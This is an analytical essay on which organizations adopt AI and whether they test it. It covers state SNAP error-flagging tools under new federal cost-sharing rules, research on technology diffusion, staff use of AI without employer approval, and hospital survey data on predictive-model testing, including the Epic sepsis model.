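From October 2027, when fiscal year 2028 begins, a state's SNAP payment error rate will determine what share of its benefits the state must pay. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) gives the range of each error-rate band and the number of states in it.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States in this band in 2025 |
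|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | 13 |
| Above about 13.3% | 0% for now | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

For the first year, a state can choose whether its share is based on its 2025 or 2026 error rate. After that, each year's share depends on the error rate three years earlier. States in the last row get a delay, until fiscal year 2029 if their 2025 rate was high enough, and until fiscal year 2030 if their 2026 rate is high enough.

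Missouri would save about $75 million a year by moving down one band. Its error rate was 8.67 percent in 2025, and its residents received about $1.5 billion in benefits in 2024, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). At that error rate, the state would owe 10 percent of the cost of benefits, or $150 million a year. If the rate fell just below 8 percent, it would owe 5 percent, or $75 million. That would require removing a little over 0.67 percentage points of error, or about $10 million in wrong payments, so Missouri would save about $7.50 for every dollar of error it eliminated. A further fall from 7.9 to 6.1 percent would remove almost three times as much error but would not reduce what the state owes.

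The same law reduces what states have to spend on preventing mistakes. Since October 2026, the federal government has paid only a quarter of their administrative costs, down from half. *Nevada will pay $19M more for SNAP this year* (The Nevada Independent, 2026) reports that the change costs the state $19.4 million in its first year, and that the head of its benefits agency told lawmakers the agency might leave jobs unfilled to save money. Hiring also works slowly, because a new caseworker often needs a year or more to master the rules, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026). That paper comes from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group that wants Congress to repeal the cost shift. Allison Buffett of the Bipartisan Policy Center, another Washington research group, told Axios that the law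 has helped push state governments into using AI.

The delay gives the worst performers a reason to put off improving. New Jersey cut its error rate from 14.33 to 6.86 percent in a year and may owe about $100 million as a result, while a state that stayed above the upper limit would owe nothing at first. New Mexico's rate is 16.81 percent. The official in charge of its program said that reducing errors was the top priority but that her division was choosing the timing carefully, because improving too soon could cost the state more, according to Ballotpedia's *USDA releases SNAP error rate data*. These rules alone could produce the pattern that Ref and colleagues found, with the most activity among states that have moderate shortfalls. If so, the worst performers would be holding back because improving could cost them money, not because they lack the ability to act.

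### The states buying AI

At least four states have bought or funded AI tools to find errors in SNAP cases, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, which draws on reporting by Proof News. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS, which has pitched it to dozens of states. The system gives potential errors a risk score so caseworkers can check the most likely ones first. West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for a machine-learning system. Michigan uses a tool called MiCARA, which combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before a caseworker approves a case. A state spokesperson told States Newsroom that MiCARA runs on Google's Vertex AI platform (*Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*,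 2026).

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers still make the decisions, so these are flagging systems. The three states are cautious about autonomy, but they look more eager given how little evidence they had. SAS's product was new, and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the states' systems as "untested". Seven members of Congress from Florida called the technology "new and relatively unproven" in a letter questioning their state's plan.

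The 2025 error rates are a fair baseline for comparing these states with the rest, because that fiscal year ended before Michigan and Nevada began using their tools and before Florida funded its own. The next table uses the official rates, which Bergh and Rosenbaum reprint. It shows how far each state's rate must fall to reach a cheaper band and how much the state would then save each year, based on Bergh and Rosenbaum's estimates of benefit costs.

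| State | Error rate, 2025 | Rank among 50 states (1 = lowest) | Points above the next band down | Yearly saving from reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 6.22% | 10 | 0.22 | $50 million |
| West Virginia | 6.69% | 11 | 0.69 | $30 million |
| Michigan | 9.89% | 30 (tied) | 1.89 | $150 million |
| Florida | 12.97% | 42 | 2.97 | $300 million |

The buyers are not the worst performers. Their average rank is about 23, slightly better than the 25.5 expected for four states picked at random. Only some of them stand to gain from a small improvement. Of the 35 states that face a bill, Nevada is the third closest to a cheaper band and West Virginia the fifth closest, but Michigan is tied for 27th and Florida is 33rd. If four of those 35 states were picked at random, they would include at least two of the five closest about 9 percent of the time. A pattern like this is more likely to arise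 by chance than that figure suggests, because the cutoff of five was chosen after looking at the data.

West Virginia also looks less like a marginal case when the comparison starts a year earlier. Its error rate in 2024 was 9.43 percent, according to *State-Reported Summary Data, Active Cases*, a table from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS). The rate then fell by almost three points without help from the new tool, which was not yet fully running. If the rate falls again in 2027, the tool may get credit for a trend that began before it.

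The Nevada Independent reports that Arizona, New Mexico and Rhode Island have also approved emergency money or contracts to reduce errors. Some of that spending may have nothing to do with AI, but counting all three states as buyers would move the average rank from 23 to 31, on the worse side of the middle. An earlier study for USDA describes case-screening tools in Connecticut, Kansas, Rhode Island, Utah and Virginia, so the four buyers aren't the first to use software to pick out suspicious cases. Journalists identified the four buyers, and nobody has shown that the other 46 states don't use AI. *State strategies to improve SNAP payment accuracy*, from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, describes a survey that may allow a better test. In spring 2026, the Urban Institute asked all 50 state agencies what they were doing or considering to reduce errors.

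The software's low price relative to the possible savings may explain why such different states bought it. Nevada's tool cost about $1 million, and crossing the line would save the state about $50 million a year, so the purchase pays for itself if it raises the chance of crossing by 2 percentage points. West Virginia needs a 3-point increase and Florida just over 1. Almost any state facing a bill therefore has a financial reason to buy, however well it is run and whether or not it can check the tool's work. The calculation also leaves out any harm to recipients, most of which the state does not bear.

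Timing weakens the case somewhat. West Virginia's tool will arrive too late to affect the 2026 error rate, so it can't reduce the state's bill until fiscal year 2030. Florida's unofficial rate for 2026 was 14.49 percent as of March, according to States Newsroom's *Increasing SNAP error rates could be good news for Florida (really)* (2026). If the final figure stays above the upper limit of 13.3 percent, Florida will pay nothing until 2030, avoiding a bill of about $1 billion a year. A tool that brought the 2026 rate below that limit would have triggered the bill, which is far larger than the tool's $4 million price.

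### What the tools have found so far

Michigan's tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per case. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that this was "a massive improvement" and that staff could check relatively few cases by hand. Michigan pays about $3 billion a year in benefits, so it would have to remove about $57 million of errors to reach the next band. At the reported pace, the tool would find $600,000 a year. Even if each error would otherwise have recurred every month for a year, the total would be $7.2 million, or about an eighth of the $57 million. The tool could find more if Michigan used it on every case, as Knezek said the state planned to do.

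SAS reported that its system helped Nevada's caseworkers identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. If overpayments fell by $130,000 every month for a year, Nevada's error rate would drop by about 0.16 points, most of the 0.22-point reduction it needs. This kind of tool can therefore make a real difference in a state close to the threshold but very little in one far from it. However, SAS sells the system, and caseworkers might have found some of the errors without it.

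In June 2025, Nevada also began asking applicants for proof of their housing costs and interviewing them more often. Kelly Cantrelle, who oversees the program, said that the error rate was running below 6 percent in 2026, but that the state hadn't yet "seen the fruits" of the two software systems it launched that March and April. In The Nevada Independent's *Despite low error rate, Nevada may still need to pay millions*, she attributes the earlier errors mostly to a deliberate choice to have caseworkers accept people's word about their rent so that they could pay benefits faster.

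If she is right, the payment error rate is a poor measure of ability. A capable agency can accept more errors to work faster, while a less capable one can keep its rate down by demanding documents that some eligible people can't produce. Chance also affects the rate, because Nevada's reviewers check only about 160 cases a month. The state's rate fell from 6.71 percent in 2023 to 5.94 in 2024, then rose to 6.22 in 2025, crossing the 6 percent line twice. APHSA (2026) warns that these rates can fluctuate significantly.

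The error rate is also weak evidence of whether a state can use such a tool safely. To judge that, an outsider would need to know whether the state tested the tool on past cases and how often it flags correct ones. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags correct cases, although the state's earlier automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan learned about MiCARA from Knezek's testimony, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Its letter to the department, *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), requests records and notes that the decision had received little public discussion.

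### Wrongful denials

The payment error rate leaves out cases where a state wrongly rejects an eligible family or cuts off its benefits, which is one of the most harmful mistakes a state can make. These cases count only in a separate measure, the Case and Procedural Error Rate, which carries no comparable penalty.

An invented example shows how this could distort the use of a flagging tool. A state pays $100 million in benefits, of which $10 million is overpayment, so its error rate is 10 percent and the state must cover 15 percent of the cost. The tool flags cases worth $20 million, of which $4 million is overpayment and $16 million is correct. If caseworkers checked each flagged case carefully and removed only the overpayments, the state would pay $96 million with $6 million of errors, a rate of 6.25 percent. If they were overloaded and closed every flagged case, the state would pay $80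 million with the same $6 million of errors, a rate of 7.5 percent.

Both rates fall in the 5 percent band. The state would owe $4.8 million if it checked the cases carefully and $4 million if it closed them, because it would be paying less in benefits. Closing the cases would also take less staff time. But it would take $16 million from people entitled to it, and the payment error rate would not include any of that loss.

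There is no evidence that caseworkers in the four states do this, and Nevada says that its system has not led to wrongful denials or delays. But Bergh and Rosenbaum write that some states have already tried to lower their error rates partly by making SNAP harder for eligible families to get. A state that closed flagged cases without checking them would look like a success for AI in the federal figures. A fair comparison of states with and without such tools would also have to count wrongful denials.

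## Which firms adopt first and which copy them

Research on how new technologies spread has usually found that struggling organizations adopt them later than better-off ones, even though they may have reasons to automate. This finding is the strongest general evidence against the idea that adopters are less able than non-adopters.

### Rogers's adopter categories

The sociologist Everett Rogers brought together hundreds of studies of farmers, doctors, schools and others in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which he revised until 2003. He classified adopters by how many standard deviations their adoption date fell from the average.

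| Category | Date of adoption | Share of adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | More than 2 standard deviations before the average | 2.5% |
| Early adopters | 1 to 2 before | 13.5% |
| Early majority | Up to 1 before | 34% |
| Late majority | Up to 1 after | 34% |
| Laggards | More than 1 after | 16% |

Rogers found that people who adopted earlier generally had more schooling, higher social status and larger farms or companies, and coped better with uncertainty and risk. He linked these traits because anyone who tries an unproven idea needs enough money to absorb the loss if it fails. Early adopters can therefore be both more able and more tolerant of risk, but an organization's wealth does not protect the people its decisions affect.

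Rogers also warned of a "pro-innovation bias" in his field, because researchers mostly studied innovations that had spread widely and that they assumed people should adopt. One of the founding studies, by Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross in 1943, followed the spread in Iowa of hybrid seed corn, which gave farmers better harvests. The model of good and poor judges predicts Rogers's pattern for a technology that benefits everyone, so the pattern is weak evidence about who would be first to adopt a bad one.

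Early adopters in these studies could also be cautious. Many of the Iowa farmers first planted the new seed on only part of their land. Rogers concluded that such trials matter more to early adopters, because later ones can rely on their neighbours' experience. Relying on neighbours works for farmers with similar soil and weather. A benefit agency learns much less from another state's experience with an AI system, because the two states' clients, records and rules are different.

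### Size, management and productivity

American census data show a similar pattern for AI. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 474,000 of the more than 850,000 firms that were sent a 2018 survey. Fewer than 6 percent had used any of five AI-related technologies, such as machine learning and machine vision, in 2017. Most firms with over 5,000 employees had used at least one, so the share rose to 18 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees. Among about 75,000 startups, those using AI tended to have leaders who were younger but better educated and more experienced.

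McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, used a mandatory survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants, of which 22.8 percent reported some use of AI as of 2021. Larger plants were more likely to use it, and so were plants with structured management practices, such as tracking output and setting targets. A plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI.

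Other studies disagree about whether more productive firms are more likely to adopt AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI. AI is unlikely to have caused that difference, since 89 percent of the executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. But an analysis of British firms by Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026) concluded that adoption rose with firm size and that productivity was not driving it. Size is therefore a more consistent predictor of adoption than productivity, and none of these studies found that less productive firms were ahead in adopting AI.

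The gap between large and small firms has persisted as AI use has spread. The Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The figure had reached about 10 percent by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18 percent. By early October 2026 it was 24.6 percent, according to a chart of the census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the six surveys up to that date for each size of business.

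| Employees | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest businesses use AI slightly more than those with 5 to 19 employees, so the rate doesn't rise steadily with size. It also varies by industry. In May 2026, the rate was 39.7 percent in the information sector and about 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Large firms may use AI more partly because of the industries they are in.

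Most adopters are nevertheless small, because most businesses are. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 businesses are large, and that 40 percent of the large ones and 23 percent of the rest adopt. That makes 8 large adopters and about 225 smaller ones, so large businesses are 3.4 percent of adopters, compared with 2 percent of all businesses. If small firms are less able to check what they buy, they could easily account for most of the harmful adoptions.

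Firms can also show eagerness by using AI in many parts of their business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that firms with better commercial performance used AI more broadly. This counts against the idea that weak firms are the most eager, although AI may have improved some firms' results, and good results may have given others the money to expand its use.

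### Losses after adoption

Well-managed organizations can still struggle when they adopt AI. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity fell at first and improved later. They attribute the losses largely to the cost of reorganizing production. Adopters accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. They also had lower profits in the short run. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes it requires cause friction, especially in established firms.

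Older firms struggled the most, particularly if they abandoned structured management practices while adopting AI, according to a summary of work by McElheran and colleagues. Structured management makes a plant more likely to adopt AI, but the plant may drop those practices afterwards. A fair test of which organizations adopt AI needs to measure their ability before adoption, but that measure can therefore overstate how well they will manage the system later.

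Early adopters grew faster in the long run, but only if they survived the initial losses. Looking only at the survivors makes early adoption seem safer than it was. Suppose ten plants with equal output adopt AI, three close, and the other seven grow by 10 percent. A study of the survivors would show growth of 10 percent, although the total output of the original ten would have fallen by 23 percent. Public agencies, by contrast, seldom close, so they may keep running a failing system, and their clients often can't go elsewhere.

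### Chief executives' politics and the appetite for risk

Rogers's finding about risk is harder to test in companies, because few surveys measure how much risk managers accept. Bai and Ringov, in *Human Values Meet Artificial Intelligence*, use political ideology as a partial substitute. They argue that conservative chief executives value stability and so avoid risky technology. Their sample contains 6,702 yearly observations, from 2010 to 2018, of large listed American companies whose leadership was politically neutral at the start. They infer each chief executive's ideology from political donations, on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative), and measure AI adoption by the number of job advertisements that list AI skills.

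Bai and Ringov report that moderately conservative chief executives adopted 90 percent less AI than moderately liberal ones, but that figure looks too high. They estimate that each additional point of conservatism lowers the logarithm of AI job advertisements by 0.453. The 90 percent seems to come from a two-point difference, which would lower the logarithm by 0.906. But if they used natural logarithms, as is usual, that means about 60 percent fewer advertisements, since 1 − *e*<sup>−0.906</sup> is 0.60. Two points is also a very large difference for this group, whose ideology scores have a standard deviation of 0.31. A difference of one standard deviation corresponds to about 13 percent fewer advertisements.

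Without statistical adjustment, the correlation between a chief executive's conservatism and AI hiring is only −0.02, compared with 0.45 for company size. The larger estimate uses only the part of a chief executive's ideology that can be predicted from the earlier politics of the company's managers and directors and of politicians, including those in its home state. This isolates the effect of ideology only if those earlier politics affect AI hiring through the chief executive alone. That would not hold if, for example, the supply of AI engineers grew faster in liberal states.

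The study also gives reasons to doubt that ideology measures a general dislike of risk. Bai and Ringov tested whether the effect depends on how much a chief executive's wealth moves with the company's share price. In that version, the effect of conservatism on AI hiring is

6.854 − 1.421 × exposure

where exposure is their measure of that sensitivity. The effect is negative only when exposure is above about 4.8, and the average is 5.0. For chief executives a little below average, the model predicts that conservatives hire *more* AI specialists. Both numbers in the formula are imprecise, since they are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

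A more basic problem is that the study measures adoption by the hiring of AI specialists, who can test and monitor a system. A company that buys software from a vendor and hires nobody to check it would count as a non-adopter, although it may be taking the greater risk. The study is therefore weak evidence that early adopters tolerate more risk, and no evidence that they use AI less safely.

### Cities and hospitals that copied others

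Organizations also adopt practices because others have. In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied how American cities adopted civil-service reform between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced political patronage with hiring on merit, usually by examination. Cities adopted it quickly where state law required it. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and characteristics such as a city's size and the make-up of its population predicted adoption at first but not later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early cities had adopted the reform to solve problems of their own, while later ones did so because people had come to expect it of a properly run city.

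That conclusion is an inference, because the study did not observe why each city acted. The cities with the strongest need may have adopted first, leaving cities too similar for their characteristics to predict adoption well. Later cities could also have had good reasons to adopt that the data did not capture.

James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell had more direct evidence because they could see how organizations used a practice after adopting it. *Customization or Conformity?* (1997) covers the use of total quality management, a method in which staff continually measure and improve their own work, at more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters fitted the method to their needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy the standard version, which gained them legitimacy (approval from outsiders) but improved their efficiency less.

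Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss questioned this sharp division between motives in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion* (2009), which also studied quality management in American hospitals. They found that early adopters wanted both to perform better and to look good, while later adopters cared more about avoiding losses. An organization that wants to impress outsiders therefore isn't necessarily careless, and how far it adapts and tests the practice is a better indication of its care.

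### Is the second wave more dangerous?

These studies suggest an alternative to the claim that the most eager organizations are the least able to automate safely. The first organizations to use an AI system may be capable ones that adapt and test it, while the greater danger may come from later adopters that copy them without doing the same work. If so, regulators who judged eagerness by adoption date would focus on the wrong organizations. Late adopters that rely on others' results can still be eager in the sense that they use AI for many decisions and give it a lot of autonomy.

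Later adopters could cause most of the harm simply because there are more of them. In Rogers's scheme, innovators and early adopters make up 16 percent of adopters, and everyone else makes up 84 percent. The first group would have to fail 5.25 times as often as the second (84 divided by 16) to account for half of the harmful adoptions.

A little evidence suggests that the next adopters are less prepared. According to *AI Adoption Research*, a British government survey, just over half of businesses that already use AI feel ready to expand their use, but only a third of those planning to adopt it feel ready to do so. However, current users have had time to learn and may have felt just as unprepared before they started. Feeling ready also doesn't mean a business can test a system.

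Arkansas adopted its formula after other states did and without first running it on its own files, so it resembles a second-wave adopter. But other late adopters may have avoided its mistakes.

Late adopters also have the advantage that they can buy a more mature product and learn from earlier failures. If a system improves from harmful to helpful between the two waves, copying may be safer than going first, even for an organization that never tests it. The second wave is more dangerous only if the harm from skipping local tests outweighs the improvement in the technology. To find out, researchers would need to record when each organization adopted a system, whether it ran its own tests, and how often the system made serious errors, but none of the census studies records all three.

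### Use by staff without an employer's decision

Adoption dates are also harder to interpret when employees start using AI on their own. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public servants in ten countries in March 2025. They asked respondents about generative AI, which produces text or images, and whether their organization had adopted AI.

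| Region | Staff who have used generative AI at work | Staff who say their organization has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% |
| United States | 70% | 32% |
| European Union (seven countries) | 65% | 19% |
| South Africa | 84% | Just over 50% |

Some respondents may not have known about their employer's systems, which would exaggerate the gap. But employers counted as adopters if they used any kind of AI, so even fewer may have adopted generative AI. The respondents came from an online panel of paid volunteers, who are probably keener on technology than other public servants, and the results are not weighted to match the workforce.

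Most of this use is administrative. More than 70 percent of the users write emails with generative AI, and work directly with the public is the least common use in every profession. But administrative use can still affect decisions. If a caseworker used a chatbot to summarize a medical file and the summary left out a diagnosis, the person deciding the claim might never learn of it, and the agency would have no record that AI was involved.

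An agency can't test, monitor or switch off a tool that it doesn't know its staff are using. More than half of Esnaashari and colleagues' respondents said there was not enough guidance on how to use these systems. Only 8 percent of the British respondents had heard of their government's framework for generative AI, which had come out more than a year earlier. An agency that has not formally adopted AI may look cautious while its staff use it widely and without supervision. If that is common, employers that formally adopt a tool and set rules for it could be safer than those that don't.

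Private businesses have the same problem. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, while about 41 percent of individuals in a separate survey used generative AI for work. Much of the difference arises because large firms, which employ more people, are more likely to use AI. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by their workforce, the adoption rate rises to 32 percent. But that paper also finds that workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not adopted it.

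*The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (Malik, 2025) reports that about 7 percent of businesses in census surveys up to April 2025 said they didn't know whether they used AI. *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) gives a figure of 13.9 percent for late 2026. The questions differ, and the Census Bureau had just replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, so confusion about the new term may explain part of the rise. Either way, some firms counted as non-adopters have people who use AI, which makes it harder to measure how adopters and non-adopters differ.

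### Low stakes and general management

Most of the AI use in these business surveys does not involve critical decisions. Among firms that use AI, 52 percent use it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in information technology, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. A bad advertisement costs the firm money but seldom seriously harms anyone. The surveys also leave out the government agencies that decide on benefits or policing. The Census Bureau now asks about 15 business functions, including human resources, so researchers could separately study firms that use AI in hiring, where a mistake can keep someone from getting a job.

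Size, education and structured management are also imperfect measures of a firm's ability to use AI safely. Good general management helps when a firm's ordinary results reveal its mistakes. A factory that counts defective parts will probably notice if an AI system starts to produce more of them. A lender that tracks only its profits and unpaid loans may not notice that a system is rejecting people who would have repaid, because those people never become customers. To find that error, the lender would have to review a sample of rejected applications or approve some of them as a test, and none of these surveys measures whether firms do so.

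## Hospitals: adoption and checking measured together

The American Hospital Association (AHA), the main trade group for American hospitals, runs the hospital surveys that come closest to a proper test of adverse selection. Every year it asks hospitals whether they use predictive models, which estimate risks such as a patient falling or being readmitted after discharge, and how many of those models they have tested on their own patients' data. The answers are self-reported. Only about half of hospitals respond, so researchers weight the results to resemble hospitals as a whole.

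### A quarter of hospitals in 2023

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023. Of these hospitals, 65 percent used predictive models. Among the users, 61 percent had tested the models' accuracy on local data, and 44 percent had tested for bias, which means checking whether a model makes more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. The other 39 percent of users had not tested accuracy on local data, so about 25 percent of all hospitals (0.65 × 0.39) were using models without this check.

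*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), an article from Nong's employer, the University of Minnesota, reports that 92 percent of the hospitals using models predicted how inpatients' health would develop and 51 percent used them for scheduling. A wrong inpatient prediction can delay treatment, while a wrong guess about who will miss an appointment mostly wastes time. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals predicting inpatient risk were more likely to test locally than those using models for outpatient follow-up. Hospitals may be testing more where mistakes are more dangerous.

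Hospitals were also more likely to test if they belonged to a multi-hospital system, had high operating margins (the share of revenue left after running costs) or had developed models of their own. The last is unsurprising, because building a model takes the same data and mostly the same staff as testing one.

### Did testing improve in 2024?

In the 2024 survey, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82 percent said they had tested it for accuracy and 74 percent for bias, but these figures include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. The lower figures from Nong and colleagues, 61 percent for accuracy and 44 percent for bias, almost certainly count only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models, because they nearly match the same year's results for that stricter standard. Comparing the two sets of figures would therefore overstate any improvement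 in testing.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that had tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Testing improved somewhat because hospitals tested more of their models, but the share that tested at all hardly changed. In both years, about 13 percent of all hospitals used predictive AI without reporting any accuracy test.

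Few hospitals say they test nothing. In 2024, 18 percent of users did not report an accuracy test, but most of these (15 percent of users) answered "don't know". A clinical department may have tested a model without telling the person who filled in the survey. But the AHA asks for the survey to be completed by whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has checked the models, the hospital probably isn't monitoring them closely.

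Hospitals in multi-hospital systems made most of the progress. The share that tested most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 66 to 76 percent, while among independent hospitals it went from 44 to 41 percent. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, so the small fall could easily be chance, but the 35-percentage-point gap between the two groups is too large for chance to explain.

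### Richer hospitals adopt more and test more

The next table combines adoption and testing in 2024. The last column is the share of hospitals that use predictive AI multiplied by the share of those hospitals that have not tested most of their models for accuracy.

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Users that test most or all models | All hospitals that use AI without testing most models |
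|---|---|---|---|
| In a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 21% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 74% | 25% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 65% | 21% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 20% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 22% |

Hospitals with more resources are far more likely to adopt predictive AI, so selection among American hospitals is advantageous. But among adopters, hospitals with fewer resources test their models less. These two differences almost cancel out. Independent hospitals are about as likely as system hospitals to be using models they have mostly not tested, because they are less likely to use any models at all. Large hospitals are slightly more likely than small ones to be using such models, since nearly all large hospitals use predictive AI.

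Independent hospitals, the weaker adopters here, account for about a third of the untested use, whereas less able organizations caused most of the harm in the invented example of 200 organizations. Independent hospitals make up about 31 percent of all hospitals but only 16 percent of adopters. They are about 2.5 times as likely as system hospitals to leave most of their models untested (59 percent compared with 24), but they would have to be 5.1 times as likely to account for half of the untested use.

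The comparison probably makes system hospitals look better at checking their models than they are. The AHA counts tests that use data from "your hospital or health system", so a small rural hospital in a chain can answer yes if the chain tested the model on data from its city hospitals, even if nobody checked whether it works on the rural hospital's own patients. The survey also doesn't measure how good the tests were. A hospital may keep using a bad model after testing it, and an untested model may happen to work well.

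### Models that come with the records system

Hospitals with few technical staff can adopt predictive AI because the vendor of their electronic health records often supplies it. Nong and colleagues found that 79 percent of hospitals that used predictive models in 2023 had at least one from that vendor. The share was 80 percent a year later.

A hospital that builds its own model has to collect years of past records, decide what to predict, train the model and connect it to the screens that nurses and doctors use. A records vendor does most of this in advance. Its software already holds each patient's test results and vital signs, so it can calculate a risk score in the background and display it next to the patient's name. The hospital mainly has to switch the model on and decide what score triggers an alert.

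Testing the model is as hard as it was before. Someone has to extract the scores, find out which patients became ill and compare the two. They also have to account for cases where a doctor acted on an alert and prevented the predicted illness. The difficulty of installing a model used to keep out many hospitals that couldn't have tested one. Bundling removes that difficulty, so these hospitals can now adopt models they can't test.

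Nong told McDill that well-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients, while rural and poorer ones buy models "off the shelf" that may have been designed for very different patients. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 55 percent of those in health systems had developed some of it themselves, compared with 23 percent of independent ones.

The choice of records vendor makes a large difference to adoption. In 2024, 90 percent of hospitals using Epic, the market leader, had predictive AI, compared with 50 percent of those using other vendors. Epic's customers tend to have more resources, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. In the 2025 survey, they were still 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than other hospitals of similar size, ownership and finances (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive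 AI at US hospitals*).

Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 80 percent of Epic's customers had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 52 percent of those with other vendors. This would be surprising if bundling simply led hospitals to skip testing. Epic's customers have greater resources, which may explain the difference. If so, bundling could still reduce testing among the poorer customers. For-profit hospitals are more consistent with the idea that bundling reduces testing, since only a quarter of those using predictive AI got it from their records vendor and 83 percent tested most or all of their models. But many belong to a few large chains, so decisions made at a handful of head offices could explain that result. The surveys show that bundling is associated with wider adoption, but not that it causes less testing.

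### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of what a local test can find involves a bundled model that Epic supplied to many hospitals. It was meant to warn staff which patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on about 38,500 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on how to evaluate medical AI, uses the case to show how a model can look successful when its developers test it on patients different from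 those it will serve.

At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to respond to about eight alerts to find one case. Doctors had already recognized many of the cases the model caught. Only 7 percent of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics in time.

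Even a hospital that read the Michigan study would not know how the model would perform on its own wards. About 7 percent of the Michigan stays involved sepsis. Suppose the figure at a smaller hospital was 2 percent, and the model detected the same share of cases and gave false alarms for the same share of other patients. Staff there would have to respond to about 26 alerts for each real case the model detected, and they might soon start to ignore the alerts.

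Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before relying on it. If that tuning was necessary, the model's safety depended on work that many hospitals were poorly equipped to do. In 2022, Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. That should make it more accurate, but a bundled model was attractive because it spared hospitals some of this work.

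A large teaching hospital with its own researchers exposed the problem, and it published its results when many other hospitals were already using the model. A small hospital could hardly have done the same study, but it could benefit from one. This is part of the case for shared testing services.

### Careful hospitals waited a year for generative AI

The spread of generative AI offers another way to see whether hospitals that test their software adopt new tools faster or slower than others. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) covers 2,174 hospitals from the 2024 survey. About 32 percent already had generative AI built into their records system, 25 percent planned to add it within a year, and the rest had later plans, no plans or didn't know.

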